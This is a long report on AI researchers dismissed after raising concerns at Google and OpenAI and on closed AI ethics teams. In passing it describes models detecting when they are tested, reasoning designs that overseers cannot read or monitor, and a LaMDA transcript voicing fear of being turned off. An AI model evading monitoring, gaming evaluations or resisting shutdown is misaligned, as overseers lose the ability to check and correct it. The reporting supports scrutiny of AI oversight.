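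Four weeks later, on 20 January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate account, saying she had triggered a security system. It said it was investigating why she had downloaded a large number of files and shared them with people outside the company. A source told Axios that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021). Simonite's sources inside Google similarly said that Mitchell was retrieving her own notes on such incidents.

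Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, after locking her out for 30 days. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules, including through the "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents". Her lawyers replied in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

Both accounts could be true. Mitchell may have broken a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination, and Google may have enforced the rule more strictly because the evidence was against the company. A court deciding whether this was retaliation would need to know which files left Google and what Google did to other employees who moved similar files for other reasons, but neither side has published that information. The timing makes Google's motives look worse, since it was punishing an employee who had publicly accused it of censorship.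 But a company that finds confidential files leaving its systems would probably investigate whoever had moved them.

Mitchell's case is also less directly about AI risk than Gebru's. Google did not object to her findings about any model, and the documents at issue reportedly concerned how the company treated a colleague. Her dismissal still left the Ethical AI team without either of its leaders, less than three months after Gebru's departure.

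### Protest, resignations and reforms

Within days of Gebru's exit, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter protesting her dismissal as "unprecedented research censorship" and "an act of retaliation". By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 people from universities, other companies and civil society had signed. On 16 December the remaining members of her team wrote to Pichai. They asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior post and commit publicly to academic integrity, and they wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her, Fortune (2020) reported.

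Far fewer people resigned than signed the letter. David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, publicly resigned over the company's treatment of Gebru. An employee named Kannan also left, saying Google had crossed a "personal red line", according to AI News (2021). Bengio moved to Apple after 14 years at Google. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, so the small number of resignations does not mean that the other signatories had changed their minds.

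Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai, and the conference that published the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a researcher in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. In May 2021 Dean admitted that the company had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

Google announced its reforms on 19 February, the day it dismissed Mitchell. The company said it would tie the pay of executives at vice president level and above partly to diversity goals, hire more people to work on staff retention, and introduce new procedures for sensitive departures. It also promised to simplify publication review. Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity", but Google did not publish the findings of its inquiry. That week it had put Marian Croak, a senior engineer, in charge of all its responsible AI research. Croak had told Gebru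 in the autumn that the paper sounded interesting, but Croak had not worked directly on AI ethics herself.

These measures dealt mainly with diversity and with how people left the company. Dean promised researchers clearer guidance on the review process and on "Google's research goals and priorities", but Bloomberg (2021) pointed out that he did not say whether the ethics team could criticise technology that Google was selling. A source at Google later said that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The reform may have made reviews more predictable, but it also gave more influence to the people with the strongest commercial interest in the result.

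### The paper's later influence

The paper came out in March 2021 with only four of its seven authors named. According to its acknowledgments, some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. One of the four is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", listed with the institution "The Aether", apparently a joke about Gebru's unidentified critics. Gebru had titled her six-page reply to them "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

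An early count on the publisher's page for Bender and colleagues' paper appears to show 493 citations and about 217,000 downloads, a large readership for a survey without new experiments. Many people read the paper because of the dispute, so these figures do not show that Google had much to fear from it in November 2020. Judging Google's motives requires knowing what its managers expected at the time, when they had only a draft.

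Whether the paper was right also matters little here, because a company can suppress a mistaken paper for commercial reasons or have a legitimate complaint about how its procedures were followed for a correct one. The paper expressed doubt that larger models would bring researchers closer to general language understanding, and later progress in language models has made that doubt harder to defend. Its warnings about bias and undocumented data do not depend on that prediction.

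Google had limited control over the paper because Bender had tenure at a university. She could give the draft to a journalist and publish the paper whatever Google decided. If all seven authors had worked for Google, the public might never have heard of it. The blocked papers that outsiders know about are therefore probably not typical, because someone involved was free to talk or willing to risk a job.

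## Who else was dismissed after raising concerns, up to early 2026?

Between March 2022 and January 2026, Google and OpenAI dismissed at least four more employees who had raised concerns: Satrajit Chatterjee and Blake Lemoine at Google, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI. Only Aschenbrenner was clearly safety staff. Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation and Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, so both did work close to that of ethics staff. Chatterjee was an engineering manager. None of them objected to a test for dangerous capabilities, so their cases are better evidence of how companies treat unwelcome warnings than of how they evaluate risk.

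### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip paper

Chatterjee thought Google had exaggerated a research result. In April 2020, a team led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini announced that their AI could arrange the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Jeff Dean, who later defended blocking Gebru's paper, was a co-author. Chatterjee had a doctorate in automating chip design, and part of his job was to find out whether Google could sell the method. He gives the most detailed account of the dispute in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which he swore to under penalty of perjury.

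In tests in 2020, his team found that commercial software was competitive with the AI, and that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, reliably did better. Chatterjee also objected to how Goldie's team had compared its method with two commercial tools on 20 sections of chips. The AI came first on 13, but it needed eight different variants to do so. The commercial tools ran on default settings, and one lost automatically whenever it failed to run.

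Counting the best of several variants has much the same effect as rerunning a safety test until the model passes. If eight variants and two commercial tools were all equally good, and their results were independent, one of the variants would come first on about 16 of the 20 sections. If the variants were effectively one method, they would win about 7. They actually won 13, which is between these figures, so if Chatterjee's description is right, the comparison does not show that the AI was better.

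Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, describe what seems to be the same comparison as a blind study. They report that their method beat one tool by 13 to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and that Google has used it in several generations of its AI chips. They also say they gave Google's reviewers short scripts that got much better results from the AI than Chatterjee's team had reported, in effect accusing him of weak elicitation.

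Outsiders still disagree about who was right. The journal Nature published the Google paper in June 2021, but Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that Nature later had doubts about it. According to Goldie and colleagues, Nature's investigation ended in their favour in 2024. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the comparison after hearing the authors' objections, and their version of the AI still did not beat the commercial tool.

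Chatterjee first used the word "fraud" with his supervisor and other senior staff in October 2020. Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a maker of chip design software, and he feared that the exaggerated claims would mislead that company. The e-mails he quotes are more ambiguous than his accusation. In one, Goldie suggested making no claim about how well the AI would work on other kinds of chips, and letting the customer work out for itself that the method did not compare "*that* favorably".

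He sent his team's results to Dean the same month and sent a memo to several executives in November. Eli Collins, a vice president, defended him as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. Megan Kacholia, who ended Gebru's employment a few weeks later, agreed. But in April 2021 Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for, among other things, "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and ruled out promotion that year.

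Chatterjee and several colleagues then wrote a paper on their findings. On 23 March 2022 Google refused to let them publish it, and Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and the board. Google dismissed him, apparently on the same day, about 17 months after he had first spoken of fraud. (His complaint gives the date as 23 May, evidently a slip, since he sued on 6 May.)

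Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* reported that Google said only that the researcher was "terminated with cause". Goldie said that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022) reported that his lawyer denied this and said he had always wanted openness about the science.

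If Chatterjee quotes the warning accurately, Google punished him at least partly for making the accusations. But an employer may reasonably object to a manager who repeatedly accuses colleagues of fraud, which means deliberate deception, without proof. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator who wrote that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. Chatterjee denies saying so, and says the investigators never asked about the substance of his claims. The committee that rejected his paper would not look into misconduct either. Goldie and colleagues call that committee independent, but Chatterjee says its chair reported up to Dean.

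He had already written to Pichai about the paper in June 2021, so his threat to go to Pichai was probably not decisive by itself, though going to the board would have been new.

One of Chatterjee's co-authors, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, had taken his name off an earlier report at his manager's request. In June 2021 he asked Chatterjee to restore it, but wrote, "I am afraid of retaliation from my managerial chain." This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect. Yazdanbakhsh still worked at Google after Chatterjee's dismissal, although Chatterjee says the company denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion for spending too much time on the paper. Since the two men had the same findings, the fact that Google dismissed only Chatterjee gives some support to its position that the problem was his conduct. It could also mean that Google saw Chatterjee as the leader.

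In court, Google called the affair a disagreement between scientists about chip design. Judge Frederick Chung replied in a tentative ruling in July 2023 that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). He let the claims of retaliation and wrongful termination proceed. At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations would support the claims if they were true, so Chung did not decide why Google dismissed Chatterjee.

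### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he shared a document with Google's top executives that included LaMDA output describing a deep fear of being turned off, CNN (2022) reported. Google put him on paid leave in early June and dismissed him in late July.

Google said that Lemoine had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", according to Cyprus Mail (2022). When it suspended him, Google had said that he leaked confidential information, tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot, and talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's allegedly unethical activities, Fortune (2022) reported. The company also said it had discussed his claims with him for many months and found them "wholly unfounded". LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, according to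 the statement in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

Lemoine replied in a blog post titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work". He compared himself to earlier members of Google's ethics staff, including Mitchell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022). He also disputed the story about the lawyer, saying that LaMDA had asked for one and he had only introduced them, according to Lodewick's *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022). After his dismissal he said he was taking legal advice, but no ruling or settlement is publicly known.

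The evidence of retaliation is weaker here than in the other three cases. Google listened to Lemoine for months, nearly all the AI researchers who commented thought he was wrong, and most companies would punish an employee for sharing confidential material with outsiders. His contact with Congress is a different matter, because lawmakers can hardly oversee AI companies if employees risk their jobs by talking to them. It is unclear how much this contact influenced Google's decision.

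Gebru and Mitchell had warned Google that people might come to believe such systems were sentient. Mitchell knew Lemoine well and used to introduce him as "Google's conscience" to new employees interested in ethics.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or the key ideas behind them. He showed it to some colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

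He described the consequences in a podcast interview, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The leadership was unhappy that the board had started asking it about security, and HR gave him an official warning. OpenAI dismissed him several months later, in spring 2024.

Woo and Palazzolo, who first reported the dismissal, gave alleged leaking as the reason. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, on the same grounds. Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, but he is not known to have raised a concern.

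According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive information and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI at the time. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI (AI about as capable as people at most work) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He had reportedly shared the document about six months before his dismissal, so OpenAI either found out late or knew earlier and chose to wait before acting.

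He also said OpenAI told him that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. If so, the memo led to his firing even if sharing the document was a real breach, because he would otherwise have received only a warning. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer but later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. No court has examined the conflicting accounts.

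Another possible motive is that OpenAI wanted to remove a suspected opponent. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He was also one of the few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return. He said that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done during the attempt. If this was the motive, the memo could have mattered mainly as a sign of disloyalty. That would still be a bad reason to punish someone for informing the board, since the board is supposed to supervise the executives he was complaining about.

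### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

Beiermeister opposed ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which Altman had announced in October 2025 and which would allow sexual content. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. Accounts of her opposition come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story in February. It is not clear from these accounts which executives heard her objections or when.

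The planned feature had obvious commercial appeal. Fortune (2025) cited a study by the investment firm Ark Invest, which found that AI platforms for adults had raised their share from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year, in a market once dominated by OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. Competitors were also moving toward similar features, and xAI had given its chatbot Grok a sexualised animated companion.

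OpenAI told Beiermeister it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency, which carried the opening of the Journal's story. She called the allegation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and denied that her dismissal was connected to any issue she had raised. No ruling or settlement is publicly known.

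Many headlines paired her dismissal with her opposition to adult mode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* gave the company's reason in the title and her criticism of the feature just below it. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because a senior policy executive probably objects to some product in most months. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she spoke out, whether he worked on adult mode, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other executives. Outsiders may never find out, because companies usually keep such investigations confidential, partly to protect the person who complained.

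### Why a resignation is not retaliation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher. He resigned to warn the public about AI and gave up his equity, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). On 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. He later accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and agreed to testify before the New York City Council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

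Retaliation means that an employer punishes an employee for raising a concern. Coxon chose to leave Anthropic and gave his public warning afterwards, so his departure was not a punishment for it. He also chose to give up equity, which makes his sincerity more credible but is not evidence of how Anthropic treats critics. It would be different if a company responded to a former employee's criticism by taking back shares they had already earned. Whether a company can do that depends on the exit contract.

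Dismissals and resignations are not always easy to tell apart. A company can make an employee's work so unpleasant that they have no realistic choice but to resign, and courts may treat this as a dismissal. A company may also describe a dismissal as a resignation, as Gebru says Google did. Counting either as a dismissal requires evidence of what the employer did. Including every resignation in protest would count companies that did nothing to the person who left, but excluding them all probably misses some people who resigned because they expected punishment.

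Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported Coxon's warning while still employed there. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" This suggests that they did not expect to lose their jobs for speaking. But Anthropic itself warned of existential risks in its filing to go public, so they were not contradicting their employer. Criticising a particular test or an imminent release would challenge the company's tolerance more.

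### The four dismissals compared

Chatterjee, Lemoine and Aschenbrenner all took their concerns past their managers. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to board members, Lemoine talked to members of Congress, and Chatterjee wrote to Pichai and later said he would go to the board. Their employers may have objected to this most, although employees who take a complaint that far have often been in conflict with managers for some time. The main question in these three cases is whether the company punished misconduct or the warning itself. Beiermeister's case differs because the reason OpenAI gave was unrelated to how she raised her concern, so the main question is whether the accusation against her was true.

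| | Chatterjee | Lemoine | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and year of dismissal | Google, 2022 | Google, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Ethics or safety staff? | No | Engineer in Responsible AI | Safety | Product policy |
| Concern | Exaggerated research result | Chatbot might be sentient | Weak security | Adult mode |
| Raised with | Managers, Dean, Pichai | Executives, then outsiders | Leaders, then board members | Not clear |
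| Time to dismissal | About 17 months | About 3 months | Several months after the board received the memo | Within about 3 months of the announcement |
| Company's reason | "Cause"; earlier, unproven claims of fraud | Breach of confidentiality | Leaking | Sex discrimination |
| Employee's answer | Punished for reporting fraud | Punished for ethics work | Document was harmless; memo was decisive | Allegation is false |
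| Ruling or settlement | Claims allowed to proceed, 2023 | None known | None known | None known |

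## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in autumn 2026?

OpenAI says it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. The three say they followed the rules in force at the time, and that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

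These dismissals are more directly relevant to risk evaluation than the previous four, because all three researchers worked on testing, monitoring or justifying the safety of OpenAI's models. Two had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

### The researchers and their work

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, describes their careers and their work at the company. Korbak came from Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack.

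Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. At OpenAI she co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI dismissed her at about the time it was proposing wider use of safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for pacing.

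Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misalignment and was among the first to notice that models could detect when someone was testing them. He continued this kind of evaluation at OpenAI. He was also working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable to overseers.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people or monitoring software can check it for signs that a model plans to cheat or do harm. The written reasoning becomes less useful if a developer adopts a design that does more of the reasoning in a form people can't read, or if training makes the model leave things out.

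Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on this subject with contributors from across the industry. Safety and commercial interests can conflict here, because a design that hides some of a model's reasoning may make a better product. Astra reportedly had such a design. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

### From a suspected leak to the dismissals

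The inquiry reportedly began with a story in The Information about the technique behind Astra and the concerns it had raised. The story appeared on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak of its model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

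| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late August | METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack |
| 1 September | The Information published its article about Astra |
| September | OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app |
| 28 September to 1 October | OpenAI dismissed all three |
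| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals, and OpenAI confirmed them |
| 7 October | A research leader at OpenAI defended the decision in a memo to staff |
| 8 October | The three published their open letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI replied in a public statement |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman |

The exact date of the dismissals is uncertain. Free Press Journal dates them to 1 October, but OpenAI said in a 9 October statement only that they happened the week before.

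Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI found from the phones that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Free Press Journal attributes the chats to only some of the three. Greenblatt was working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research at the time. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing him details of its model designs. The researchers deny this, and Greenblatt has denied wrongdoing.

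Disappearing messages delete themselves after a set time. Somebody leaking secrets might use them to destroy evidence, but people also use them to protect their conversations if their phone is stolen or hacked. The setting shows that a conversation took place and that its participants did not want to keep it, but not what they discussed. Using it could itself be a breach if OpenAI required staff to keep records of their dealings with outside researchers, but the company has not said whether it did.

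OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR and Redwood to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Some contact between OpenAI's safety staff and Redwood's was therefore part of the job. Whether these particular chats were part of it depends on what they were about and on whether Greenblatt took part in the investigation.

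Korbak and colleagues write that they did not leak information about Astra and do not know who did. They add that the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for designs that overseers cannot monitor. They don't explain how, but a rival company that reads about a gain from such a design has more reason to copy it. This makes them unlikely sources for the article, though someone who told a trusted colleague elsewhere about the design might not have expected it to reach a journalist.

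The Wall Street Journal did not name the three researchers in its first report. It added their names later, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a blog's summary of the press coverage. The researchers say they did not tell the media about their dismissal and would have preferred to stay out of the news.

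### The two accounts

OpenAI has publicly given one explanation for all three dismissals. On 1 October it said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

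The reasons for each individual are known only from the researchers, who describe what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them:

| | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The way he communicated with METR | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | Gaining access to an executive's e-mail |
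| The researcher's answer | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed | She had permission, asked for its removal, then opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| OpenAI's public position | He broke clear policies on sensitive information | The same | The same |
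| Records that could settle it | His messages to METR and the policy in force when he sent them | The documents he shared and his managers' replies | The mailbox's access log and her requests to the IT department |

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing.

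METR could not have investigated the attack without learning confidential information about OpenAI, and Korbak, as its technical contact, would have had to discuss some of it. The dispute is therefore about whether he went further than the company had authorised. Korbak and colleagues say that internal policies "were being developed in real time" because nobody had run such an investigation before. OpenAI says the policies were clear. These accounts could both be true if the company introduced a clear rule partway through and Korbak missed it or read it differently. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the policy and the date it took effect, which would reveal no technical secrets.

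OpenAI's statements leave some doubt about whether METR was a factor in the dismissals. The company told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least one of the reasons. But Forlini reported that the company's comments to Fortune did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

Balesni's defence resembles that of Aschenbrenner, who disagreed with OpenAI in 2024 about which parts of a document were sensitive. The same disagreement could easily arise over Balesni's work, because it is hard to negotiate limits on a type of model design without revealing something about the designs one's own company is considering. The 2024 dispute gave OpenAI good reason to write down exactly what staff may share, and if it did, Balesni's appeal to custom is weaker.

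He also says that board members and top executives knew about his talks with other companies, and that he understood that senior people supported the talks. If true, this is a strong point in his favour, but none of those people has confirmed it publicly. Their support for the talks also might not have covered every document he shared.

Wang's explanation is the easiest to check. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and she could not log out herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without labeling them. After she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive and asked IT again to end the access.

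If that is the whole story, dismissal was a very harsh response to a mistake for which the company was partly responsible. But OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Neither statement makes clear whether each of them had broken policies repeatedly or whether the company was adding up the violations of all three. This matters for Wang because an access log showing one opened message would support her account, but a log showing dozens would not.

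Her case also sits oddly beside the others, because a message in an executive's inbox has no obvious connection with METR, Greenblatt or Astra. An honest leak inquiry might well discover an unrelated breach while checking who had seen what. A company that wanted to be rid of somebody might also look through her records until it found something. Balesni argues that this is what happened to all of them. He invited OpenAI to send them any specific concerns and wrote, "I expect they will not, because our firing was pretextual." (A pretext is a stated reason that covers up the real one.)

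The three also mention rumours inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo written for the board. They say nobody at the company raised this with them before or during the dismissals, and they believe the rumours are based on a mistake.

### What is still missing

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, or whether the information did any harm. It has not published the findings of its investigation or said who decided to dismiss them. It may have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this, since describing leaked information can make the leak worse and employers usually avoid discussing former employees' misconduct in public. But these reasons would not explain withholding details from the researchers themselves, who presumably know what they did.

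The researchers have not published much evidence either. Their letter includes no messages to METR or Greenblatt, no edited documents and no correspondence with managers or the IT department. They may no longer have access to their work accounts, and they may still owe OpenAI confidentiality. Neither side can probably recover any messages that disappeared from Signal. The letter is more carefully worded in places than the posts that accompanied it. Balesni wrote on X that he had never shared company secrets, while the letter says of Korbak that he "made every effort" to act within the policies.

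Little has been published about why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The order of events suggests a reason but doesn't prove it. They had campaigned inside the company for models that overseers can monitor and for more outside scrutiny. Two of them helped with an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI. A month after METR's report came out, all three had lost their jobs.

But the same order of events would be expected if OpenAI's account were true. An inquiry into a leak about Astra's readability would naturally begin with employees who understood the subject and often talked to people outside the company. Most would be safety researchers, and many would have argued for readable reasoning and outside scrutiny because that was their field. The three researchers' advocacy could therefore be connected to their dismissal without having caused it, since their work gave them a reason to criticise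 OpenAI and also more chances to break its rules on sensitive information, or to appear to have done so.

OpenAI had other reasons to worry about protecting its secrets. Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI had also been strengthening its security since August, and a company that has just tightened its rules may punish conduct it used to tolerate, regardless of who did it.

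OpenAI's treatment of other employees also gives its account some support. If it were punishing people merely for wanting slower or safer development, it could have dismissed any of the 394 signatories of the July letter, but it is not known to have dismissed any others for signing. This evidence is limited, because no company could easily dismiss hundreds of staff, and three prominent dismissals might be enough to discourage the rest from speaking out.

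The way OpenAI carried out the dismissals counts most against it. According to the researchers, it gave them brief spoken reasons and no chance to answer the rumour about the memo. Korbak says his reason came without details. A company confident of its findings would normally want to put them to the person concerned, if only to rule out a misunderstanding. However, leak inquiries are often hasty and secretive, and this account comes entirely from the people OpenAI dismissed.

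OpenAI most likely did begin by looking for a leak, because The Information's article gave it an obvious reason to. But that doesn't explain why it dismissed the three researchers, when it could have responded to careless handling of information with a warning. Its leaders may have been less inclined to be lenient with employees whose campaigning they found inconvenient. Balesni thinks the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Testing this would require knowing how OpenAI treated staff in other departments who mishandled comparable information.

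### The letter's recommendations

The three addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the company's risk tests, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its recent promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access.
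2. It should preserve overseers' ability to monitor its most advanced models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with changes that reduce this ability further.
3. It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those outside. It should say publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external organisations.

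OpenAI said it accepted all three recommendations. In a memo to staff, the research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with them and stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR reported that the memo went out on 7 October, the day before the researchers published the letter, so OpenAI's leaders had evidently already seen the letter. In its public statement, the company repeated that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

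The second recommendation would probably require the biggest sacrifice from OpenAI. If a less readable design performs better, keeping the promise means selling a weaker model while competitors may be selling stronger ones, so Balesni wanted several companies to commit at once. The letter quotes public remarks by Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leading scientists, that the readability of models' reasoning is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI's leaders and the three researchers thus seem to agree about the danger, but they may disagree about how much performance to give up because of it, and a general statement of support does not settle that question.

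The third recommendation, writing rules for contact with outside researchers, would take much less work. Some lawyers and managers could write the rules in a few weeks, and the rules would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff. Without them, employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably avoid some that the company would have welcomed.

The researchers say that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, have had a chilling effect, leaving former colleagues "afraid to speak" and unsure about working methods that used to be normal. Wang wrote on X that the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three are not neutral witnesses, and they had already left when the effect began, so they must have relied on what colleagues told them. Their claim is still plausible. An employee who takes over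 as METR's contact will know that OpenAI dismissed the previous one, Korbak, and may answer fewer questions even if the company had good reasons. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reported that they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

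The letter contains 11 sets of questions. Several are about details missing from the public record, including what the researchers shared, with whom, and why this was serious enough for dismissal. Another is whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. An honest answer to that question could show whether these dismissals are part of a pattern.

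The lawmakers connected the case with the warnings that two employees had sent to executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Presumably they meant that Congress had learned about an important safety problem from employees who talked to a newspaper, after the company had failed to mention it.

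Calling the three researchers whistleblowers takes a side, because a whistleblower reports wrongdoing. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their normal work with outside researchers, and Wang says she opened an e-mail by accident. None of them claims to have been dismissed for reporting a specific violation. The lawmakers' questions are useful whether or not the three were whistleblowers.

They gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply, but such a letter has no legal force, and it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. OpenAI had taken three weeks to reply to an earlier letter that Casar sent on 10 August. In a response published on 2 September, Casar called that reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

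## What happened to the ethics and safety teams that companies closed?

A company can also lose its internal critics by closing their team, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI closed six ethics and safety teams between 2022 and early 2026. Twitter dismissed nearly everyone on its team. The other companies reassigned most of the staff, but outsiders know much less about whether those people continued the same work.

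### The six closures

| Team | Closed | Size | Company's explanation | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About 24 | Separate teams for specific issues work better | Moved to product teams, according to Meta |
| Twitter: Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | November 2022 | 18 | Company-wide cuts | Apparently stopped |
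| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | The work belongs in product teams | Shrank, and partly moved to product teams |
| OpenAI: Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 | More testing of current models, less theory | Merged into other research |
| OpenAI: AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not known | Not clear | Economic research moved; the rest split up |
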